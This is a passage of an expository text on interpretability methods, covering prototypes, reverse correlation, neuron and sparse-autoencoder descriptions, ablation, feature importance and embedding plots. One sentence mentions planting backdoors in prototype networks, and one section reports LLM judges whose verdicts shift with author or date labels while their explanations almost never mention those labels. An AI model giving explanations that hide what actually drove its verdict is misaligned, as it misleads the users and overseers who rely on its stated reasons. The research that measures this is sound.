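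A feature can be typical of a judgement only because it is common everywhere. The same calculation for the dislikes gives image 3 (110), which also contains nudity. Comparing the two prototypes suggests that humour and explosions distinguish likes from dislikes better than nudity does. The separate correlations show the same pattern, although the user also responds to nudity.

Selecting prototypes needs only table access, but the result depends on how the analyst measures similarity. For photographs, analysts usually compare embeddings from another network. The interpreter may process two pictures quite differently even when those embeddings are nearly identical.

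### ProtoPNet: prototypes inside the model

A network can also use prototypes to make its predictions. In 2019, Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. For example, it might classify a bird as a cardinal because the bird's head resembles the head of a cardinal in a training photograph.

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers for each patch.
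2. The network calculates the squared distance d² between every patch and every prototype, which is a list of the same length.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
4. A final layer adds up these similarities, multiplied by weights, to score each class.

With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance (d²) of 0 gives a similarity of 9.2, 0.1 gives 2.4, and 1 gives 0.7. During training, the software repeatedly replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same class, so that people can look at it.

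ProtoPNet computes its scores from similarities to its prototypes, so its explanation is part of its computation. But if we train it on another interpreter's judgements, it is only a surrogate, and its prototypes may not be the interpreter's.

A second problem is that ProtoPNet measures similarity between lists of numbers, so its scores can differ from how similar two images look to people. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) showed that carefully designed noise, and even ordinary JPEG compression, could change ProtoPNet's similarity scores in ways that made no sense to a human viewer. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were, and found a clear gap between their ratings and the model's. The explanations also made people trust wrong predictions.

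Later networks of this type remain vulnerable. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, manipulated the prototypes of such networks and planted backdoors in them. "This looks like that" therefore describes the arithmetic correctly, but the viewer still has to guess what the two patches have in common, such as a colour, a texture or the shape of a beak. Changing one of these at a time and recalculating the similarity would help to identify it.

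### Reverse correlation: prototypes from people

Random noise can take the place of gradients when the interpreter is a person, because nobody can calculate a person's gradients. In a typical reverse correlation experiment, a participant sees the same blurry face hundreds of times with different random noise on top, and decides each time whether it is smiling. The analyst averages the noise from the "yes" trials and the noise from the "no" trials, then subtracts the second average from the first. Noise that made no difference cancels out, and what remains shows which changes influenced the judgement. Adding this difference to the original face gives a picture of what the participant counts as a smile.

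The stimulus doesn't need to contain a real signal. Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed people thousands of patterns of pure noise and told them that half contained the letter S. None did, but averaging the patterns in which people reported an S produced a blurry S.

Averaging works well only if the judgement resembles a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose the noise makes two spots on a face either lighter (+1) or darker (−1), and a participant says "yes" whenever they match. The "yes" patterns, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), average to 0 for both spots, just as the regression weights were zero for the user who liked nudity or explosions but not both. Similarly, if someone recognises two different kinds of smile, the average may look like neither.

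If each pixel in a 128 × 128 image is tested separately at the 5% level, about 819 of the 16,384 pixels would be false positives even if the participant answered at random. The analyst therefore needs to correct for multiple tests, as with mined rules.

The other problem arises when researchers compare groups. They often average the noise over all participants in each group, then ask new people to rate the two resulting faces, for example for trustworthiness. Cone and colleagues (2021) showed in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure* that this produces too many false positives. Even if both groups have the same idea of a face, their average images will differ a little by chance, and a large number of raters can detect that difference reliably.

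As a rough calculation, suppose that the raters' difference scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that the chance difference between the two faces has a standard deviation of 0.3. A test at the 5% level then finds a significant difference about 24% of the time with 20 raters and 54% of the time with 100, so recruiting more raters makes the problem worse. The analyst should create a separate image for each original participant and test whether the difference holds across participants. In a study of a single person, the analyst can compare the images from two halves of the trials.

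### Top-activating examples of a single unit

Researchers also use prototypes to describe individual units inside a language model. They run the model on a large collection of texts and list the passages where a unit's activation is highest. If these passages all mention cats, the researchers call the unit a cat unit.

This label can be wrong about which inputs activate the unit. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied the units of a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate features. For each unit, they gave an LLM 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten similar ones. The unit's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. Among 1,347 units that had scored very well on interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 50% or less, and 23 had 20% or less.

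Ten passages give only a rough estimate of a unit's sensitivity. If every unit had a true sensitivity of 80%, about 44 of the 1,347 would fire on five or fewer passages by chance, but practically none would fire on two or fewer. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 23 worst cases, and bad passages don't explain them either. People who didn't know the source of each passage rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a unit as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it.

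One known cause of low sensitivity is that a "maths" unit may not fire when a more specific "algebra" unit does. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was lower in autoencoders with more units. Someone who relies on a unit to detect harmful requests could therefore miss many of them, even if all of the unit's top examples are harmful requests.

Top examples also don't show what the unit does to the model's output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit that fires on words such as "cat" and "kitten". Amplifying it makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. A full explanation of the unit includes both its input side ("cat unit") and its output side ("affection unit").

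They built an LLM agent that writes and tests all three descriptions. For the input side, it writes texts that should activate the unit and closely related ones that should not. For the output side, it amplifies the unit and records which words become more or less likely. For the connection, an LLM judges whether the evidence supports the proposed link between the two. Of the units whose input and output the agent could describe reliably, 70.7% had different meanings on the two sides. This percentage depends on how strictly an LLM counts two meanings as the same. On a sample of 40 units, the LLM's scores for the connection agreed well with those of two researchers.

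### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Much of this work studies the units of sparse autoencoders because researchers had come to find a model's own neurons too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) called many neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

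In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape found in both. Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated may have grown out of each other during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

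The 90% is a preliminary estimate that depends, as Cammarata acknowledges, on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one thing. A description can nearly always be made broad enough to cover a neuron's top examples, so it needs to be tested on new text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also made it possible to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

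These results show that the descriptions contain information about what activates the neurons. But random text is an easy comparison, because it rarely comes close to fitting the description. Text that almost fits, like the near misses in the work on input and output, would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have one dominant function, but some are polysemantic.

Anthropic's researchers interpreted neurons by their outputs. A neuron affects the rest of the model by adding a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, so it can fire for many reasons and still make the same contribution. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the name "John" in response to two very different prompts, one about a program that cracks passwords (John the Ripper) and one about who wrote the last of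 the four Gospels. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap interpreted what neurons add using the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts at a model's intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

So part of the dispute is about what "one meaning" refers to. The John neuron looks polysemantic on the input side but has one meaning on the output side. The two studies counted different things, so Shone and Dunlap's low figure doesn't confirm that 90% of neurons have one job. Other recent work also favours neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder units do. Linsefors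 (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition in the neurons would cause too much interference, and expects superposition only in the numbers that pass between layers.

Critics doubt how much follows from readable neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

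The number of neurons is also an obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a list of 286,000 meanings would not explain why the model chose a word. This argument is only about the size of the task, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim.

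One can also judge the descriptions by whether they are useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

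## Ablation: removing or changing part of the input

Ablating a feature means removing it and seeing what changes. Blandfort and colleagues note that neuroscientists gained many early insights into brain regions by studying patients with damage to one of them. Researchers now use the word "ablation" for three procedures, which need different kinds of access and are used to answer different questions.

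| What the analyst does | Access | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| removes a feature from the table and refits a surrogate | table | whether predicting the judgements requires the feature |
| changes a feature and asks the same interpreter again | query | whether the interpreter uses the feature |
| disables a component inside a model | internal | whether the model needs that component |

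Refitting a surrogate without a feature can give a different answer from editing that feature out of the input. Suppose a user likes all images with explosions and no others, and smoke and explosions always occur together in the table. Refitting the surrogate without the explosions column doesn't reduce its accuracy, because smoke predicts the likes equally well. But if we edit an explosion out of a photograph and leave the smoke, the user no longer likes the photograph.

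### Refitting a surrogate without the feature

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) calls this procedure leave-one-covariate-out, where a covariate is a feature. The analyst fits one surrogate to all the features and another to all except feature j, then compares their errors on held-out cases:

importance of j = error without j − error with all features

Without the nudity column, images 2 and 5 have the same description (humour and explosions), but the user likes only image 2. Any surrogate must therefore get one of them wrong, so it can classify at most five of the six images correctly.

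| Feature left out | Images that now look the same but have different judgements | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 6/6 |
| nudity | 2 and 5 | 5/6 |
| humour | 1 and 5, 3 and 4 | 4/6 |
| explosions | 0 and 2 | 5/6 |

Nudity therefore matters as much as explosions, despite its zero correlation with the likes.

An interpreter may rely on a feature that gets a low score, as the smoke example shows. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, explain that leave-one-out scores measure only what a feature adds to the others. These scores are useful for deciding which measurements to stop collecting, but they leave information that two features share out of both features' scores.

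Du and colleagues' alternative converts the features into independent ones, measures the importance of those, and divides it among the original features. Suppose features A and B are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a judgement equals A exactly. Leaving out A raises the squared error by 0.36, while leaving out B doesn't raise it. Their method gives A an importance of 0.68 and B an importance of 0.32. These scores correctly show that both features carry information about the judgement, but someone who wants to know what the interpreter uses would be misled about B.

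### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, avoids refitting. The analyst shuffles one column of the table, so that each case gets the feature's value from a random case, and measures how much worse the same model's predictions become:

importance of j = average of [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

Here yᵢ is the judgement of case i, and L is a penalty, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The function f is usually a surrogate, but it can be the interpreter itself if the analyst can query it.

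Under the example rule, nudity affects the prediction only in images with both humour and explosions, which are images 2 and 5. A random shuffle adds nudity to image 2 with probability 4/6 and removes it from image 5 with probability 2/6. On average, one of the six predictions is wrong, so the importance of nudity is 1/6, or 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.39 for humour and 0.17 for explosions.

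These numbers partly depend on judgements that nobody collected, such as those for 000 (image 0 without the humour) and 001 (image 1 without the nudity). Across the four functions that fit the six collected judgements, the importance of nudity ranges from 0.17 to 0.28 and that of humour from 0.33 to 0.44.

In real data, shuffling can produce impossible cases, such as retired children and people who finished school before they were born (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*). Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed how much this can distort a ranking. They simulated data with ten features of known weight, two of them strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight, while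 linear models kept the right order.

The cause is extrapolation. If two features rise and fall together, the training data contains no cases where one is high and the other low, so the model's predictions for such cases are close to arbitrary. Shuffling either feature creates many of them. Hooker and Mentch also trained random forests on data where only the first of two correlated features affected the outcome. For ordinary cases, the forests' predictions correctly depended on only the first feature, but for unusual combinations they also varied with the second, which made it look important.

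This is mainly a problem for surrogates. If we shuffle features and query the interpreter itself, its answers to strange cases are real facts about it, although we may learn little from them about its ordinary judgements. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a model that computes x₁ − x₂ when the two features are always equal. The model outputs 0 for every real case, so nobody who uses it on real cases will notice that it depends on x₁, but shuffling x₁ triples its average squared error.

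One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among cases that are otherwise alike. In the six images, humour values can be swapped between images 1 and 5, which both have nudity and explosions, and between images 3 and 4, which have only nudity. Images 0 and 2 match no other image, so their humour values stay the same. Without using any unjudged combination, this gives importances of 1/6 for nudity, 2/6 for humour and 1/6 for explosions, the same as the losses from refitting. They match because the two methods estimate the same quantity if errors are squared, as Du and colleagues show. Restricted shuffling therefore also assigns no importance to information that features share.

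When features are numbers such as age or income, few cases match exactly, so the analyst can instead predict the feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this can still produce values outside the observed range, so they first convert each feature to a normal distribution and convert it back afterwards. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on each other. An analyst would need to check that condition.

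The choice of method can change the conclusion. Hooker and Mentch shuffled the temperature column in data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important when they kept the original model, but quite unimportant when they trained a new one on the shuffled data, presumably because the new model could get much of the same information from columns such as the season.

### Changing one input, and features that back each other up

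To find out what a single judgement relies on, the analyst changes one feature and has the interpreter judge the image again. As noted in the section on heatmaps, removing either the nudity or the humour from image 5 (111) reverses the dislike, while removing the explosions changes nothing. All three edited images are in the table, so unlike the Shapley values, this result doesn't depend on which of the four functions is true.

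Single removals miss features that can replace each other. Suppose another user likes an image if it contains a cat or a dog. In a picture with both, removing the cat changes nothing and neither does removing the dog, so both animals seem irrelevant. Removing both turns the like into a dislike. (Shapley values avoid this mistake by averaging over removals in every order, which gives each animal half the credit.)

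It helps to test in the opposite direction as well, starting with neither animal and adding one at a time. This gives different results for "or" and "and":

| The user likes images with | Removing one animal from a picture of both | Adding one animal to a picture of neither |
|---|---|---|
| a cat or a dog | no change | dislike becomes like |
| a cat and a dog | like becomes dislike | no change |

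With more features, the analyst may have to test groups. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so it makes sense to begin with features that seem likely to do the same job, such as two signs of the same topic. Testing varied images also helps, because the cat's role would be obvious in any picture without a dog.

Refitting can similarly miss a feature that matters when two features are interchangeable because of the data rather than the interpreter's rule. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of features together and refitting. If the refitted model predicts the judgements just as well without smoke or without explosions, but much worse without both, the judgements depend on at least one of them, or on something that accompanies them.

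### What to put in the gap

Setting a digit in a table to 0 is easy, but removing a dog from a photograph leaves a hole that the analyst has to fill.

| Replacement | For a dog on a lawn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| zero | black pixels | the black area may still have the shape of a dog |
| mean | the average colour | the outline remains, and a flat grey patch is unusual too |
| resampled | the same area of another photograph | it may contain a cat, or half of one |
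| matched real content | more lawn | the editing may change other details |

People also react to whatever replaces the removed part. A black bar over part of a body could make the user think of nudity more than the original picture did. The choice of replacement can reverse a result, as it did for some heatmaps of AI-generated photographs when researchers filled regions with an average colour instead of blurring them.

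Matched content is usually the best replacement because the edited input remains something the interpreter could plausibly encounter. In text, for example, the analyst can replace a word with another of the same kind instead of deleting it. As a control, the analyst can make an equally large edit that should not matter, such as replacing one patch of lawn with another. If this edit also changes the judgement, the interpreter may be responding to signs of editing.

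We can also learn from removing everything except the feature. Blandfort and colleagues mention a study that masked the foreground of images to check whether a classifier was relying on the background. If a classifier still labels images as "cow" when the cows are covered, the meadow is enough to produce that label, but this doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the meadow when the cow is visible.

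### Bubbles: showing people random parts of an image

When the interpreter is a person, researchers often hide most of an image and vary which parts remain visible. *Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a technique that does this with small, soft-edged windows at random positions. *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) used it to find out which parts of a face people need for different tasks. Forty-five students first learned to recognise ten people, each photographed with a neutral and a happy expression. Then a third of them had to name the person, a third had to identify the person's gender, and a third had to say whether the face was expressive.

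1. The software split each photograph into six layers, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and kept the coarsest as a constant background.
2. It covered the other five layers with a grey mask and opened random windows in it.
3. It adjusted the number of windows so that each participant was right 75% of the time.
4. For each location, the researchers divided the number of correct trials in which it was visible by the total number of trials in which it was visible.

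If the left eye was visible in 200 trials and the participant was right in 170 of them, the left eye would score 85%. A location that made no difference would score about 75%.

Participants needed 33 windows on average to identify a person, 20 to determine gender and 15 to recognise an expression. In the finest layer, they used the eyes, mouth and chin for identity, the eye on the left of the picture for gender, and the mouth for expression. A computer program that looked for the largest differences between the pictures used partly different regions, so the participants were not just using whatever differed most.

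Bubbles shows which regions help people to answer correctly. For an annotator, we may be more interested in what leads to mistakes, or there may be no correct answer. In either case, the analyst can compare the windows from the "yes" and "no" trials instead. *The dual nature of the human face* applied Bubbles to judgements with no correct answer, with 50 people rating the trustworthiness of computer-generated faces and 50 rating their dominance.

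Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, raised two objections. The first concerns people whose judgement is a weighted sum of the pixels. For them, a Bubbles map shows only regions where the pictures to be distinguished differ. If someone wrongly believes that raised eyebrows indicate happiness, and the eyebrows are the same in both expressions, the map will not show this mistake. Reverse correlation, which adds noise to the whole picture, would reveal it.

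Their second objection is that people may judge fragments differently from whole pictures. Someone might normally recognise faces by the eyes alone but use the mouth when the eyes are hidden. The map would then highlight both. Gosselin and Schyns had tried to rule this out by showing that people recognised faces about as well from the highlighted regions as from the whole face. But Murray and Gold point out that this would also happen if those regions contained several features that could replace each other. They tested Bubbles on a task with simple geometric patterns. Earlier reverse correlation experiments had shown what people use in that task, and Murray and Gold found that the windows drastically changed people's strategies. The problem may be smaller for faces, which we often see partly covered.

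### Changing a label for a language-model judge

It is easy to change one detail of a text and leave the rest the same. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this with two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions from ELI5, a dataset collected from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The prompt contained the two texts, followed by a sentence about the supposed origin of each, such as that a human wrote it or that it was written in 1950. The judge had to choose the better text and briefly explain why.

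The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again. The texts and their order stayed the same, so a preference for the first text could not explain a change. For example, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it was labelled "new" and the second "old", but in 42% after the swap, a verdict shift of 30 percentage points.

| Preference | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
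|---|---|---|---|---|
| new (2025) over old (1950) | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| human over unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| human over LLM | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| LLM over unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In another test on the ELI5 answers, GPT-4o preferred experts to unknown sources by 18 points. None of the explanations in any condition mentioned a label, and they referred instead to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

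*The Silent Judge* defines the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but the reported numbers are net differences. If 35 of 100 verdicts flip towards the newer label and five flip towards the older one, the reported shift is 30 points, although 40 verdicts changed. The small shifts are also uncertain. With 100 pairs, a shift needs at least six flips to be significant at the 5% level, even if all of them are in the same direction. None of the four results for "LLM over unknown source" meets this standard, though all are in the same direction.

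*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows three of the results for stories, with the share of explanations that mentioned the label in brackets.

| Judge | New over old | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
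| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

The judges also preferred older authors to younger ones, by up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. None of the explanations for verdicts on the stories mentioned age. Gender made little difference, with shifts between −6 and 4 points and no consistent direction. The average shift across all labels and judges was about 23 points for stories and 18 for answers.

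The title *The Judge Who Never Admits* is too strong. When judging answers, Qwen3 mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and the date in 57%, while Gemma mentioned them in 58% and 46%. The date still shifted their judgments by 32 and 37 points respectively. The other four judges mentioned education in at most 7% of explanations and never mentioned the date.

Explanations can also mention a label that has no visible effect. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's explanations and 25% of Gemma's, but the models' verdicts shifted by a net −3 and 0 points. Some verdicts may have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out. Even so, counting how often explanations mention a label would have been a poor way to find out which labels matter.

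The swap is strong evidence that these judges used the labels, since nothing else in the prompt changed. It is less clear whether they should have, because a date or an expert author can be legitimate evidence about a factual answer that the judge cannot check, though this is harder to defend for stories. Some combinations must have been implausible, such as a 1950 date on a recent Reddit answer, and judges may react differently to labels that they meet in practice. The explanations may have left out the labels simply because the prompt asked for a brief reason and not for everything that influenced the verdict.

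Nearly all of GPT-4o's results are identical in the two papers, so they probably come from the same runs and are not independent evidence. The judges are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may respond to labels less, or mention them more. The experiment is easy to repeat, since testing one pair of labels on 100 pairs of texts takes 200 queries.

### Ablating a component inside a model

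With internal access, the analyst can leave the input alone and replace the output of one component while the model runs. The component might be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information between words. This again raises the question of what to put in the gap. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several answers:

- **Zero ablation** replaces the component's output with zeros.
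- **Mean ablation** uses its average output over many inputs.
- **Resample ablation** uses its output on another, randomly chosen input.
- **Optimal ablation** uses whichever constant does the least damage to the model's answers.

For example, suppose a component outputs 1 for half of all inputs and 3 for the other half. The model squares this number, so its answer is either 1 or 9.

| Ablation | Replacement | Model's answer | Average squared error |
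|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| resample | 1 or 3 at random | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| mean | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| optimal | 2.24 | 5 | 16 |

Without any information about the input, the error cannot be lower than 16. Li and Janson call this part of the damage deletion, because the model has lost information it needs, and the rest spoofing, because the replacement gives the model false information. Resampling makes the model treat one input as another, while zero may be a value that the later components never received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference (2024)* likewise found zero ablation too aggressive. Maintaining good performance required keeping more components than with mean ablation.

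Li and Janson tested the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something to someone. The model should complete each sentence with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the older methods therefore came from spoofing.

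They also compared the methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a nearly identical sentence with different names. This is the equivalent of matched real content, but someone has to construct suitable sentences for every task. Counterfactual ablation's ranking of the components correlated 0.91 with optimal ablation's, about 0.83 with those of mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 with zero ablation's.

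Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, so low damage alone isn't a reason to choose it. It measures whether the model needs the component's output to vary with the input. If a component always outputs the same value, mean and optimal ablation will do no damage, even if the model would fail without that value. Zero ablation would reveal that failure.

None of these replacements solves the problem of compensation, in which other components make up for part of the ablated component's effect. Suppose component A adds 4 to the score for the right answer, and a later component B adds 3 only when A's contribution is missing. Ablating A lowers the score by 1 and ablating B changes nothing, but ablating both lowers it by 4. This is the cat-or-dog problem inside a model, except that B is inactive until A is ablated.

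The analyst can measure A's own contribution by ablating it while holding B at its original output of 0. The score then falls by 4 points, compared with 1 point when B can react, so B compensates for 3 points. Ablating A and B together also shows their joint importance, but the analyst has to suspect this pair first, because there are many pairs to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs.

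Another approach is to ablate everything except a small set of connections and see whether the model can still do the task. This also disables any backup outside the set. In Li and Janson's experiments with the Mary and John sentences, the best sets of 1,000 connections had 62% less error with optimal ablation than with mean ablation. So how much of the model seems necessary for a task depends partly on what replaces the rest. Other sets may also work, as the exhaustive search of the small XOR network showed.

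## Visualising the cases and their judgements

An analyst can only ablate a feature that somebody has thought of, but looking at many cases at once can suggest new ones. Blandfort and colleagues use "visualisation" for anything that condenses data enough for a person to look it over, such as a plot, a few examples or a short summary. To explain an interpreter, the condensed version has to keep the link between inputs and judgements. For example, a map of 10,000 posts by topic describes only the posts until we colour the ones that the annotator marked as aggressive.

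### Plotting inputs and colouring them by judgement

Dimensionality reduction replaces a long list of numbers with a short one, usually two numbers that give a point's position on a plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with weighted sums. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance.

In the six images, the first component is nudity minus humour, with 48% of the variance, and the second is explosions, with 36%. The plot is therefore a grid with one image at each position:

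| | Humour without nudity | Nudity and humour | Nudity without humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| explosions | image 2: like | image 5: dislike | image 1: like |
| no explosions | image 0: dislike | image 3: dislike | image 4: like |

With the likes in colour, we can see at once that explosions make a difference only in the left column, which the correlations did not show. But the plot leaves out the third component, nudity plus humour, which accounts for the remaining 16% of the variance. If we added the two unjudged combinations, 000 would land exactly on image 3 and 001 on image 5, even though under the example rule the user likes both combinations and dislikes both images.

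PCA does not use the judgements. If an annotator's judgement depends entirely on insults, even a single one in a long post, but insults account for little of the variation between posts, the colours will look thoroughly mixed. Linear discriminant analysis instead finds the direction that best separates the judgements. The resulting plot can be misleadingly clean, because with 100 posts and 768 numbers per post the method can usually separate any two groups perfectly, including groups assigned by coin toss.

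### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

For embeddings, two principal components are often too few. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. The first two principal components covered only 6.6% of the variance and gave a fuzzy cloud. t-SNE and UMAP gave clusters with recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. They do this by aiming to keep each point near its closest neighbours, without preserving most other distances.

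t-SNE works in three steps.

1. It turns the distances d from point i to the other points into probabilities of being its neighbour, proportional to exp(−d²/2σᵢ²).
2. It chooses σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The analyst sets this number, called the perplexity.
3. It moves the points around on the plot until their neighbour probabilities there, which are proportional to 1/(1 + d²), match the original ones as closely as possible.

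UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together while pushing all points apart. It pulls more strongly than t-SNE, so its clusters are more compact.

| Method | What it tries to preserve | What is unsafe to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | as much variance as possible | that overlapping points are similar |
| t-SNE | each point's nearest neighbours | anything from the size of clusters, the distance between them or the width of the gaps |
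| UMAP | each point's nearest neighbours | the same, and that compact clusters are uniform |

Across four datasets, de Bodt and colleagues found that t-SNE was best at preserving nearest neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve all distances, were best at reproducing the overall distances.

Cluster size is unreliable in t-SNE because σᵢ adapts to the density around each point. A tight group of nearly identical posts and a loose group of varied ones can look equally dense. t-SNE can also show gaps where the data are continuous. In plots of human genetic data, a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between the parents' clusters. Similarly, essays whose LLM grades rise gradually from low to high could look like separate types.

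Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that we cannot infer the strength of clusters from a t-SNE plot. If we add the same constant C to every squared distance, each term in the first step is multiplied by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels when the terms are scaled to add up to 1, so the plot stays the same. Suppose points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 gives 100 and 108, or distances of 10 and 10.4. Points in different groups are now only 4% further apart than points in the same group, but t-SNE can draw the same two clusters as before.

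Clusters in a t-SNE plot can still be real. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE separates groups that are far enough apart in the original data, and the construction above keeps the order of the distances, so each point still has the same nearest neighbours. But readers cannot tell from the plot whether the difference between groups is large enough to matter.

t-SNE plots can also hide clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups clearly. They then added one point at the centre, which became the nearest neighbour of most other points and so made the two clusters vanish from the plot. They chose this point to disrupt the plot, so such failures may be rare in ordinary data. A single added point affected UMAP less, but UMAP was also unstable when all distances were nearly equal.

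The evidence on outliers conflicts. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) rates both methods above PCA for identifying outliers, partly because of a user study. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, and found that t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest while PCA kept most of them apart. They also proved that no t-SNE plot can show a point as extremely far from all the others. Someone looking for unusual cases should therefore also check a PCA plot or the original distances.

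Misreadings are common in published work. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers that used such plots for visual analysis. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often to compare distances or densities. 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. About half of the uses of PCA were also unsuitable. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers widely used PCA to identify clusters, which t-SNE and UMAP do better.

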